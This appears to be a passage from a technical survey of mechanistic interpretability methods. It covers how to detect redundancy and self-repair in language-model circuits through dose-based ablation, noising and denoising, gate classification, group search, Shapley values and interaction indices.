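In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that there is a single mechanism after all, in which a later unit responds to A with a fixed gain whether or not A is ablated. If the gain is negative, the later unit counteracts A's signal in the intact model, and ablating A removes that counteraction. Ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only the intact and ablated states, and two points fit either a straight line or a sudden switch. The researchers therefore changed A by varying amounts.

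Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on classifying statements as true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the asserted fact and so had the opposite answer. They measured the *margin*, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, accounted for between 53% and 57% of the effect on the answer.

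They set the core's activation with a dose λ:

activation = midpoint of the pair + λ × half the difference between the statement's own value and its partner's.

If a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, a dose of 1 on the true statement leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which carries no information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2, well beyond the value for the false statement. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose varies by prompt. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave one name mover a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

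The second intervention, made in the altered run, holds the core at a given dose and replaces the activation of a later unit r with the value r takes on the partner statement when the core is given the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the margin is r's contribution, E, which is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r opposes it. The core has the same activation with and without the replacement, so its own contribution cancels. E is a total effect, including whatever r does through later units, so it is more informative than r's direct effect, but measuring it requires intervening on r.

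Their law states that

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here *own* is what r contributes at the neutral dose, using information that reaches r by other routes, and γ is the gain. They call r a *counterweight* if γ is negative and a *relay* if it is positive. For example, if own = 0.5 and γ = −2, r contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 at the neutral dose and 2.5 when the core is fully inverted.

Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates from the weights alone, looking for units whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". The candidates included neurons, output channels of attention heads, and directions calculated from the weight matrices. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 fitted the law by their test. Fifty-two were counterweights, which opposed the core, and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each unit's line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict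 the unit's contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the unit's range of response. Responses levelled off beyond −1, so the law applies only between −1 and 1.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven followed the law, all with negative gains, including five that they list as backup name movers. One of the negative name movers had a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Of the three exceptions, two barely responded. The third was the other negative name mover, whose curved response became almost straight once they also controlled the first. They conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a coupling that is active all the time.

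### Opposition, backup and the shape of the response

The straight-line fits don't fully support this conclusion. The count of 68 comes from testing whether each slope differs from zero, but a unit that acts like a switch can also have a nonzero slope. For example, a unit that contributes 0 at a dose of 1, and 1 at doses of 0 and −1, has a fitted slope of −0.5. The predictions at ½ and −½ are better evidence, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that these show a smooth response and can't rule out other smooth curves. They add that including a quadratic term hardly changes the slope, but that is nearly guaranteed when the doses are symmetric around zero.

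They also fitted averages over several hundred statements. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still be a straight line. Curves for individual statements would show whether this happens.

A negative gain doesn't imply opposition in the intact model, because the intact contribution, own + γ, can be zero or positive. In the construction that Gong and colleagues used for their Proposition 1, the dormant backup contributes (1 − q) × w, where q is 1 with the primary path present and 0 with it removed. This contribution is linear in q with a negative slope, so the backup would count as a counterweight under the dose law. Yet it opposes nothing in the intact model and completely replaces the primary path when that path is removed. One of the seven "counterweights" in the GPT-2 results is a likely example. It is the third name mover, which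 Wang and colleagues found to support the correct name.

The shape of the response and the unit's contribution once A's signal is gone are therefore separate properties. The table shows three invented units.

| Unit | Intact (λ = 1) | Half dose (λ = ½) | Neutral (λ = 0) | Can support the behaviour without A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opposition | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| Proportional backup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
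| Switched backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Each unit's contribution grows by 1, so measuring the growth alone can't distinguish the units. To show fixed opposition, an experimenter must find that removing the unit alone improves performance in the intact model and that removing it makes no difference once A's signal is gone. To show that a unit is a backup, the experimenter must find that removing it at the neutral dose harms performance. Intermediate doses are needed only to show that the backup switches on, in which case the response should stay flat before it rises.

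Real units can combine these patterns. The four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues examine most closely oppose the right verdict in the intact models but come to support it as the dose falls. One neuron in Gemma goes from −2.1 to +3.9. If such a unit becomes positive only after the core's signal has reversed, it would add nothing after a neutral ablation. If it is already positive at zero dose, it is partly redundant with the core.

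The evidence for fixed opposition is fairly good for the true-or-false task. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. A score calculated from the weights, which measures how closely a unit's inputs align with what the core writes, also predicted how the gains ranked by size (correlations between 0.55 and 0.82). These correlations are evidence that the units are connected, but a backup that switches on would need such a connection too.

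The GPT-2 evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues found the backups after ablating all three name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues altered only two, so a backup that acts only when all three are missing would have stayed inactive. Their control is also fragile. Without the intact dose, two of the seven heads no longer qualify, and one head that the core can't reach does qualify. Because they studied one main task, at a single answer position, and selected candidates for recognisable vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of the proportion in language models generally.

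### Measuring both responses together

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of compensation on indirect object identification. They identified *copy-suppression heads*, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. They then ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the recovery in the logit difference into reduced suppression, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced a recovery of 0.97. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32, other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalisation 0.14.

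Known opposition thus accounts for about a third of the recovery. Fixed opposition could explain more of it, because Gupta and colleagues may not have identified every opposing unit and because the 0.51 measures only changes. A unit going from −0.5 to 0 adds as much to it as one going from 0 to 0.5.

Another of their experiments, on the Pythia models, suggests that the copy-suppression heads and the backup heads respond to different things. The experiment blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads but left it available to the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they would if they responded directly to the retrieved name. The backup heads, which had contributed more after full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less, so they seem to react to a wider change in the computation. This is compatible with a fixed gain, which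 can include indirect routes, but a missing direct signal isn't enough to explain why the backup heads contributed more after full ablation.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads' response mattered by holding those heads at their intact outputs at the answer position. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing a direct contribution of 0.85 lowered the logit difference by 0.58. When they also kept 34 backup heads from responding, it fell by 0.88, so the response had prevented 0.30 of the drop. Yet the direct effects of the remaining heads, excluding copy-suppression heads, had risen by a net 0.07. The 0.30 includes the backups' effects through later units, and the 0.07 includes heads whose changes worked against the answer. Adding up direct effects can therefore make backups look less important than they are.

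The amount of compensation also depended on the model. In the smallest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, removing a direct contribution of 0.80 left the logit difference 0.07 higher than before. The network compensated for slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest model compensated for about a third. A backup found in a small model may therefore be a poor guide to backups in a larger model, at least on this task.

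### When the second unit does not change

All these studies look for units whose activity changes when another unit is removed. Under overdetermination, the remaining unit's activity may not change. If A and B each provide enough input to drive a third neuron to its maximum, ablating A leaves B's output unchanged. The third neuron's output barely changes either, so neither measurement shows that B alone is now driving it.

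The six neurons that favour a vowel after "an" show how this could happen in a language model. In the additive calculation that reproduced those measurements, removing the layer-14 neuron lowers the log-odds of a word beginning with a vowel by 4.5, both directly and in total. Because the direct and total effects are equal, there is no apparent self-repair, even though the group is redundant for the prediction.

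Because layers run in order, removing A can't change the output of any unit in the same layer or an earlier one during a single prediction. If such a unit is redundant with A, it must already be active, and measuring it again will give the same value, so this method misses it too.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough. Finding one circuit would explain the model's performance but leave out half of the mechanism. They therefore proposed a *completeness* test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks that the two perform equally well. Their own circuit of 26 heads, backups included, passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they built up sets one head at a time, they found some whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences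 up to 3.09 apart, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. With those sets removed, heads outside the circuit had a large effect on the task, and they had not identified these heads when they examined the model after removing the name movers.

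## Restoring units in a corrupted run

Some of the heads missing from Wang and colleagues' circuit mattered only when other heads were ablated. To find them by ablation, an experimenter has to guess which other heads to ablate. Another approach is to start from a run in which the behaviour has already failed and restore one unit at a time.

### Noising and denoising

Take "The Colosseum is in" as the *clean* prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the *corrupted* one. Noising, as described earlier, copies a head's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. *Denoising* copies in the other direction:

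1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save every unit's activation.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt and record the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, replace one head's output with its saved value, and let the later layers compute from the result.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs this closes.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a unit is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A unit can pass either test and fail the other.

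Both tests can find only units whose outputs differ between the two prompts. Units that make the model predict a city name have the same outputs in both runs, so copying those outputs changes nothing. A unit that passes the denoising test is therefore sufficient only in combination with everything the two runs share.

### OR and AND gates

Suppose units A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a third unit, C, combines them and determines the output.

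If C = A OR B, and A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, then C is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising either unit in the clean run leaves the other at 1, so C stays at 1 and neither unit looks necessary. Denoising either unit in the corrupted run restores that unit to 1, which brings C back to 1.

If C = A AND B, the results are reversed. Noising either unit reduces C to 0, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone gives 1 AND 0, which is 0, and denoising B alone also gives 0, so denoising one unit at a time finds neither.

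Denoising one unit reveals the OR gate because the other unit is already in its corrupted state. The experimenter has involved a second channel without having to know which one it is. In terms of the four cells, noising A compares "both on" with "A off", while denoising A compares "both off" with "B off". If neither unit feeds the other, the gain from denoising A minus the damage from noising A is

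[P(B off) − P(both off)] − [P(both on) − P(A off)],

which is exactly the interaction defined earlier. It is +1 for the OR gate and −1 for the AND gate. In a larger network, the same subtraction gives the interaction between A and all the other corrupted units taken as a group. A positive value means that something in the group can cover for A.

The condition that neither unit feeds the other is important. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize" while the head is still corrupted, because the saved output already contains the result of the head's work. In a simple chain, where A feeds B and B alone writes to the output, restoring A also succeeds, because B recomputes its output from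 A's clean value. Each member of the chain is then sufficient in a denoising test, although neither can replace the other. (A serial pair brings nothing back only if the experimenter holds B in its disabled state while restoring A, which ordinary denoising doesn't do.)

| Structure | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | No damage | Full restoration |
| A AND B | Full damage | No restoration |
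| A + B | Half the damage | Half the restoration |
| A feeds B | Full damage | Full restoration |
| Both idle | No damage | No restoration |

Results point to redundancy only when noising a unit does no harm and denoising it restores the behavior. This is a practical reason to intervene in both directions, as Mueller recommended.

### Why small circuits lose redundant parts

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. It treats the network as a graph whose *edges* each carry one unit's output to another unit. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, noising one edge at a time. If noising an edge raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes that edge before testing the next.

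Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on an OR gate that they had built themselves. Their one-layer transformer had two heads, each with an output of 1, and an MLP that computed

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if neither is. ACDC kept one head and dropped the other. Deleting the first head it tried left the result at 1, so the deletion became permanent. Deleting the second would then have reduced the result to 0, so that head stayed. With the opposite order, ACDC would have kept the other head.

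ACDC therefore measured the cell with both heads off. But it used the result only to decide whether to keep the second edge, so the final circuit does not record that an earlier deletion made this edge necessary.

A method that learns which units to keep, by balancing performance against circuit size, also retained one of the two heads, along with some unnecessary parts. A gradient score based on Michel and colleagues' pruning work retained neither head, because with both heads on, the input to the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat, so both derivatives are zero. Conmy and colleagues thought the problem had many easy fixes but considered explaining real language models more important.

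Any search for the smallest faithful circuit should drop one of the two heads. *Faithfulness* measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output when the experimenter corrupts everything outside it. One input to an OR gate is enough for perfect faithfulness, so including the other makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

*Completeness* measures whether the circuit includes everything that can support the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*) replaced Wang and colleagues' test with a measure that other researchers had proposed and that takes less computation. They removed the whole circuit from the model and checked how much the output changed. If the circuit omits one of two redundant paths, that path stays in the model and the behaviour survives. In reliability engineering terms, a circuit that passes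 this test is a cut set.

### Sorting edges by gate

Chen and colleagues classify the edges that enter a unit by how that unit combines them. In an AND gate every edge is needed, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each makes a separate contribution. They derive two corollaries:

- Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates. Denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates.
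- The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

The corollary about complete circuits holds for a single gate but fails in its accompanying example, where an AND gate feeds a unit B1, an OR gate feeds a unit B2, and C adds B1 and B2. By the corollary, the smallest complete circuit has five of the six edges. But removing the two edges into C disconnects the other four from C, so a circuit of those two edges passes the completeness test. A circuit can therefore be complete by this measure without containing any of the redundant edges further back. Wang and colleagues' test is stricter because it also requires the circuit to match the model when nothing has been removed.

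Chen and colleagues use the first corollary to sort edges. They run a circuit search once with noising and once with denoising. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

They checked the labels for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that enter the same unit. For AND edges, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For ADDER edges, removing two changed it much more. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. Removing two edges from an OR gate with three or more inputs would also have little effect, so this check can confirm only OR gates with two inputs.

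The heads' functions, which Wang and colleagues had worked out independently, provide better evidence. The OR edges entering a unit nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as detecting the repeated name, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. Heads with the same function can plausibly substitute for one another, so the OR label seems to track real redundancy.

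### Misaligned circuits and corrupted prompts

The sorting depends on how many edges each search keeps. If one circuit is larger than the other, a moderately important ADDER edge may appear only in the larger one. The edge is then mislabeled as AND if the noising circuit is larger, and as OR if the denoising circuit is larger. Chen and colleagues call this *misalignment*. They compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, found misalignment acceptable when the sizes were about equal, and used roughly equal sizes from then on.

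That choice makes the proportions of gates hard to interpret. The noising circuit consists of the AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit consists of the OR and ADDER edges. If the two circuits are the same size, the number of AND edges must equal the number of OR edges, whatever the network is like. Chen and colleagues report roughly equal numbers of all three kinds with ACDC. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges, found mostly ADDER edges and similarly few AND and OR edges. Edge attribution patching, a gradient method, also found few OR edges. Because the proportions vary so much with the search method, they are weak evidence of how common redundancy is. ADDER gates contributed most to the output with every method, however, which fits Mueller's expectation that most joint causes are additive.

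The labels also depend on the corrupted prompt. In a made-up example, two heads each add 4 to the Rome-minus-Paris logit difference on the Colosseum prompt, and nothing else affects it. Each head adds 0 on a neutral prompt, such as "The building is in", and −4 on the Louvre prompt. The table gives the probability of "Rome" when "Paris" is the only alternative.

| Corrupted prompt | Both heads clean | One clean, one corrupted | Both corrupted |
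|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.5 |
| Louvre | 0.9997 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

With the neutral prompt, noising one head does almost no damage and denoising one restores nearly everything, as in an OR gate. With the Louvre prompt, noising or denoising one head has half the total effect, as in an ADDER gate, because the corrupted head pushes towards "Paris". The heads are the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of prompt. For indirect object identification, they replaced the repeated name with a new one, which leaves the model no grammatical reason to prefer either of the other names. For a grammatical agreement task, they changed "girls" to "girl", which favours "herself" over "themselves". This difference in prompts could by itself make OR gates harder to detect in the agreement task.

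### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues also combined noising and denoising in a single search. In ACDC, for example, they added the effects of the two interventions before deciding whether to delete an edge. They compared the combined circuits with circuits of the same size found by noising alone, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Removing a combined circuit from GPT-2 small did more damage than removing a noising circuit, so the combined circuits were more complete. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits.

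The improvement was largest with edge attribution patching. On a small artificial OR gate, this gradient method found neither input using derivatives from the clean run, but found both using derivatives from the corrupted run. The earlier example of two neurons driving a third, with output σ(10A + 10B − 5), shows why. In the corrupted run both neurons are 0, and restoring A raises the output by 0.987. The derivative there predicts a gain of 0.066, which is about 15 times too small, but the derivative is about 20,000 times larger than in the clean run. A researcher who has only enough compute for gradients should therefore take them in both runs. Even then, a threshold set for large effects could miss this pair.

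### Different runs, different circuits

If a search keeps only one member of each OR gate, different runs may keep different members. The member ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests the edges, and the member Edge Pruning keeps depends on the random starting values of its mask.

Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For indirect object identification with 100-edge circuits, noising circuits disagreed on 3.4 more edges than combined circuits did with ACDC, and on 8.4 more with Edge Pruning. At 5,000 edges the differences were 127 and 510. They take this growth as a sign that larger circuits contain more OR gates, but the difference was fairly steady as a share of circuit size, at 2–3% for ACDC and 8–10% for Edge Pruning. Averaging could also explain part of the difference, because the combined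 version of Edge Pruning averages two masks, and an average of two noisy estimates is usually more stable than either one, with or without OR gates. Averaging two noising runs would have been a useful control.

Even a tiny network can contain many circuits that perform its task on their own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. In the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

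These counts don't measure redundancy, because a circuit can stay accurate when we add an idle edge, and the enumeration counts both versions. One working channel with ten idle edges would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 perfect circuits without any redundancy. Two sufficient circuits that share no internal units would be much better evidence of redundancy, because each would work with the other missing.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar variety in language models. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, with separate prompts for common and rare words. The circuits differed between word frequencies and between repeated runs at the same frequency. Yet edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency groups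 recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. They conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation despite their different structures.

They suggest that computation can take redundant routes and that small differences in the data determine which edges ACDC keeps. This is plausible, but their results also fit a simpler account in which a common core performs the computation and the remaining edges matter little. The core's success is consistent with both accounts, because if every run keeps exactly one of two substitutes, one of them will usually appear in most runs and so enter the core. An experimenter could determine which account holds for particular edges by removing two edges together from the full model, one found only in the first circuit and one found only in the second.

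When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of its units, not just the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It can also restore substitutes that the search deleted.

### What denoising leaves open

Denoising can show that several units are sufficient without showing which of them are interchangeable. In the earlier example of four heads, A and B were interchangeable in one step, and C and D in the other. Suppose each step contributes 0.5 on its own. Noising any one head then has no effect, and denoising any one restores 0.5. The results would be the same if A were paired with C and B with D. To find the pairs, the experimenter has to noise two heads together. Noising A and B reduces performance by 0.5 in the first arrangement and has no effect in the second.

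Single-unit denoising misses redundant units that are not sufficient alone. If the behaviour requires both steps, as in the earlier example, restoring A has no effect while C and D are both corrupted. Noising A also has no effect, because B still works. All four units therefore look idle under both tests. The same happens when a behaviour has two substitute channels, each made of two units that must work together. Chen and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output, but many gates in a deep network don't.

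Dormant backups should cause a different kind of failure, because denoising copies a unit's output from the clean run, where a backup is nearly inactive. In an earlier invented example, backup B contributed 0.1 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.9 when A was missing. Denoising B would therefore restore only about 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which fits what happens when an experimenter removes both units. But only A would pass the denoising test, so Chen and colleagues' sorting would label A's edge OR and could omit B. An OR edge without a visible partner may therefore indicate a hidden backup.

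The failure affects dormant backups whose own output is small in the clean run, but not those whose output is suppressed downstream. In Gong and colleagues' construction, the backup's activation is 1 in the clean run, and a later step blocks its effect while the primary path is present. If the corrupted prompt removes the primary path's signal and sets the backup to 0, pasting in the clean value of 1 restores the whole contribution.

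An extra run should expose a backup with a small clean output. The experimenter runs the clean prompt with A ablated, which activates B, then saves B's output and pastes it into the corrupted run. In the invented example, this would restore 0.9 instead of 0.1. The experimenter has to identify A first, but ordinary denoising can do that because A's clean output restores the behaviour.

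## Searching among many units

An experimenter who already knows one channel can remove it and then test every other unit once, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. Otherwise, she has to search over combinations of units. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triplets, and its 36,864 MLP neurons form about 679 million pairs.

In larger models, even the heads are too many to test in every combination. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed about 1.7 seconds to ablate a set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and run the model on 120 questions. At that speed, testing all 523,776 pairs of its 1,024 heads would take ten days on one processor, and testing all 178 million triplets would take almost ten years. Designs that test fewer combinations rely on assumptions about how the network combines its units, and they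 can miss redundancy when those assumptions are false.

One way to save runs is to test only pairs that earlier work makes plausible. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit form 325 pairs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured interactions within this circuit. It found the serial pattern in all 36 pairs consisting of a head that steers attention away from the repeated name and an earlier head that supplies it with information. It also found that ablating the name movers did not increase the effect of three of the four backup heads that most resemble them. These heads had seemed redundant with the name movers, based on scores for each head's interaction with the rest of the model, so testing specific pairs was worthwhile. But this approach misses a redundant pair if either member is left off the list of plausible pairs, and circuit searches often drop one.

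### Group search

Suppose that either unit 2 or unit 5 out of eight can produce a behaviour on its own, and the other six don't contribute to it. Removing any single unit leaves the behaviour intact, and there are 28 pairs to test. The experimenter can instead remove all eight units, which destroys the behaviour, and restore them one at a time. If restoring a unit repairs the behaviour, she removes it again. Otherwise she leaves it on.

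| Unit restored | Units now on | Behaviour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Absent | Leave on |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Returns | Remove again |
| 3 | 1, 3 | Absent | Leave on |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | Absent | Leave on |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Returns | Remove again |
| 6 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | Absent | Leave on |
| 7 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | Absent | Leave on |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Absent | Leave on |

After eight restorations, only units 2 and 5 are off. The behaviour is absent, and restoring either unit would bring it back, so they form a minimal cut set. For 144 heads, the procedure takes 145 runs, and it works for cut sets of any size. Unlike the greedy search Mueller suggested, it can start even when removing any one unit does no damage.

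*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) analyses the reverse of this search, which starts from the whole network and deletes every part that a circuit can spare. It also describes a binary search that finds one indispensable part in a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. The experimenter can use the same idea here by restoring the first half of the list, checking whether the behaviour returns, and halving the range until she finds the unit that makes the difference. With 144 heads this takes about eight runs for each member of the cut set, so she could find a redundant pair in about 20 runs.

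One pass finds only one minimal cut set. If the behaviour needs two steps, with units 2 and 5 interchangeable in one and units 3 and 7 in the other, a search in the table's order finds only 3 and 7. The reverse order finds 2 and 5. The search can also end at a single unit that the behaviour always needs, so it makes sense to test single removals first and leave any such unit on throughout. The units in a cut set may also add their contributions rather than back each other up, so the experimenter still has to compare the joint damage with the sum of the single damages to check for redundancy.

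### When removing more units helps

Group search assumes that removing more units never improves performance, which is false when some units oppose the behaviour. Suppose that units 2 and 5 each add 1 to a score, unit 8 subtracts 1, and the behaviour appears when the score is at least 1. The intact score is 1, so removing either unit 2 or unit 5 destroys the behaviour, and the two units are not redundant. But suppose the search restores unit 8 last. While unit 8 is off, restoring either unit 2 or unit 5 brings the behaviour back, so the experimenter removes each one again and mistakes them for a redundant pair. Once unit 8 is back on, restoring only unit 2 exposes the mistake, because the score is then 0 and the behaviour stays absent.

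The effect of a real head can change sign during such a search. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that head L11H2, one of the backup name movers, has an effect of −0.36 on the task in the intact model and +0.24 once the name movers are turned off. Whether restoring this head helps or harms therefore depends on which heads the experimenter has already restored.

Repeating the passes until no single part can be deleted gives only limited protection. Hadad and colleagues show that this greedy deletion can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the network's size and still leave parts that could be removed together. In their example, three units feed an XOR. One carries the right answer, and the other two carry identical signals that cancel. Removing one of the identical units breaks the output because the other is no longer cancelled, but removing both leaves the output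 correct.

### Shapley values

Another approach is to average a unit's contribution over many states of the rest of the network. The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this by imagining that the units join one at a time in a random order. A unit's value is the average change in performance when it joins, taken over all possible orders. For two units, A joins first in one order and second in the other, so its value is

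½ × [P(B off) − P(both off)] + ½ × [P(both on) − P(A off)].

The first bracket is the gain from restoring A, and the second is the damage from removing it. The Shapley value is their average, and the interaction is their difference, as in the comparison of noising and denoising. The table gives the results for pairs whose full performance is 1.

| Pair | Gain from restoring A | Damage from removing A | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
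|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | ½ | +1 |
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has the same value as A in every row. Shapley values improve on single removal because redundant units get a nonzero value and idle units get zero. But they can't identify redundancy, because each unit gets one half whether the pair is OR, AND or additive. They also rank highly redundant units low. If any one of ten heads is enough for a behaviour, each gets a value of 0.1, less than a head that independently contributes 0.2.

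Neuroscientists apply the same calculation to brain lesions under the name *multi-perturbation Shapley analysis*. Each brain region is a unit, and each pattern of damage gives the performance for one combination of intact regions. Natural injuries leave many combinations unobserved, so researchers may have to predict the missing values.

An experimenter can ablate any combination of units in an artificial network, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations, so she has to sample. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated the Shapley values of filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. (A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image.) It used a *bandit* algorithm, which concentrates its runs on the units that might still rank near the top. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values practically destroyed the network's accuracy. This is good evidence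 that the ranking finds important filters, but it doesn't show that they are redundant, because removing 30 filters that contribute independently could have the same effect.

### Interaction indices

A *pairwise interaction index* averages the interaction between two units over different states of the other units. The Shapley version gives equal total weight to each possible number of other units left on. With only two units, the index equals the interaction in the table, so it distinguishes the OR, AND and additive pairs. Many papers reverse the sign, so that the index is negative when the units are redundant and positive when both are needed.

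The average can also reveal redundancy that removing pairs from the intact model misses. If any one of three units is enough, the interaction between A and B is 0 when C is on and +1 when C is off, so the index is +½. If all three are needed, the interaction is −1 when C is on and 0 when C is off, so the index is −½. The index distinguishes these cases even though they have the same three-way Möbius term.

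However, averaging can also hide redundancy. Suppose that a behaviour needs any two of three units, A, B and C. While C is on, either A or B is enough, so their interaction is +1. While C is off, the behaviour needs both, so their interaction is −1. These values average to 0, so the index is 0 for every pair, although the behaviour survives any single removal and fails after any double removal. Removing pairs from the intact model does reveal this redundancy.

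### Random joint removals

An experimenter can study every pair of units with the same set of runs if she removes a random half of the units in each run. To estimate the interaction between units 2 and 5, she sorts the runs into four groups according to whether each unit is on or off, averages performance in each group, and applies the usual formula. She can then sort the same runs again for units 2 and 6. The remaining units vary from run to run and add noise, so detecting weak interactions takes many runs.

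Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, used random joint removals to study how ten models name the main object in a picture. They blocked the flow of image information through selected heads by mean ablation. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head removed alone accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They then removed many sets of heads and fitted a linear model with one coefficient per head and no interactions. On average, it explained more than 77% of the variance in the answer's logit.

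That fit could still hide considerable redundancy, because a linear model can fit redundant units fairly well. For an OR pair in which each unit is off half the time, the best linear predictions are 0.25 with both off, 0.75 with one on and 1.25 with both on. Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, yet the model explains two-thirds of the variance. A network made entirely of independent OR pairs would therefore give an R² of 0.67.

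Kim and colleagues' other result is better evidence of redundancy. They scaled the logit so that the intact model scored 1 and the fully ablated model scored 0, and ranked the heads by their coefficients. They then counted how many heads they had to keep to score above 0.8 and how many to remove to score below 0.2. They had to remove many more heads than they had to keep, and the gap grew with model size. If the heads' contributions simply added, the two counts would be about equal, because removing heads that supply 0.8 would leave 0.2. When the kept heads supply 0.8 and the others can supply more than 0.2 without them, the two groups have a positive interaction. The result doesn't show which heads compensate for which.

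### Confusing one interaction with another

A *fractional design* tests only a chosen fraction of the on/off combinations. Suppose four units form two pairs, one redundant and one additive, and each pair contributes up to 1. The experimenter cuts the 16 runs to 8 by testing only combinations with an even number of units on.

| Units on | A and B redundant, C and D additive | A and B additive, C and D redundant |
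|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 |
| One from each pair (four runs) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All four | 2 | 2 |

The two networks give identical results in all eight runs, so the experimenter can't tell which pair is redundant. Whenever A and B are in the same state, C and D are also in the same state, so the design measures only the sum of the two interactions, a problem called *aliasing*. One run with an odd number of units on resolves this case. With only A off, performance is 2 if A and B are redundant and 1.5 if they are additive.

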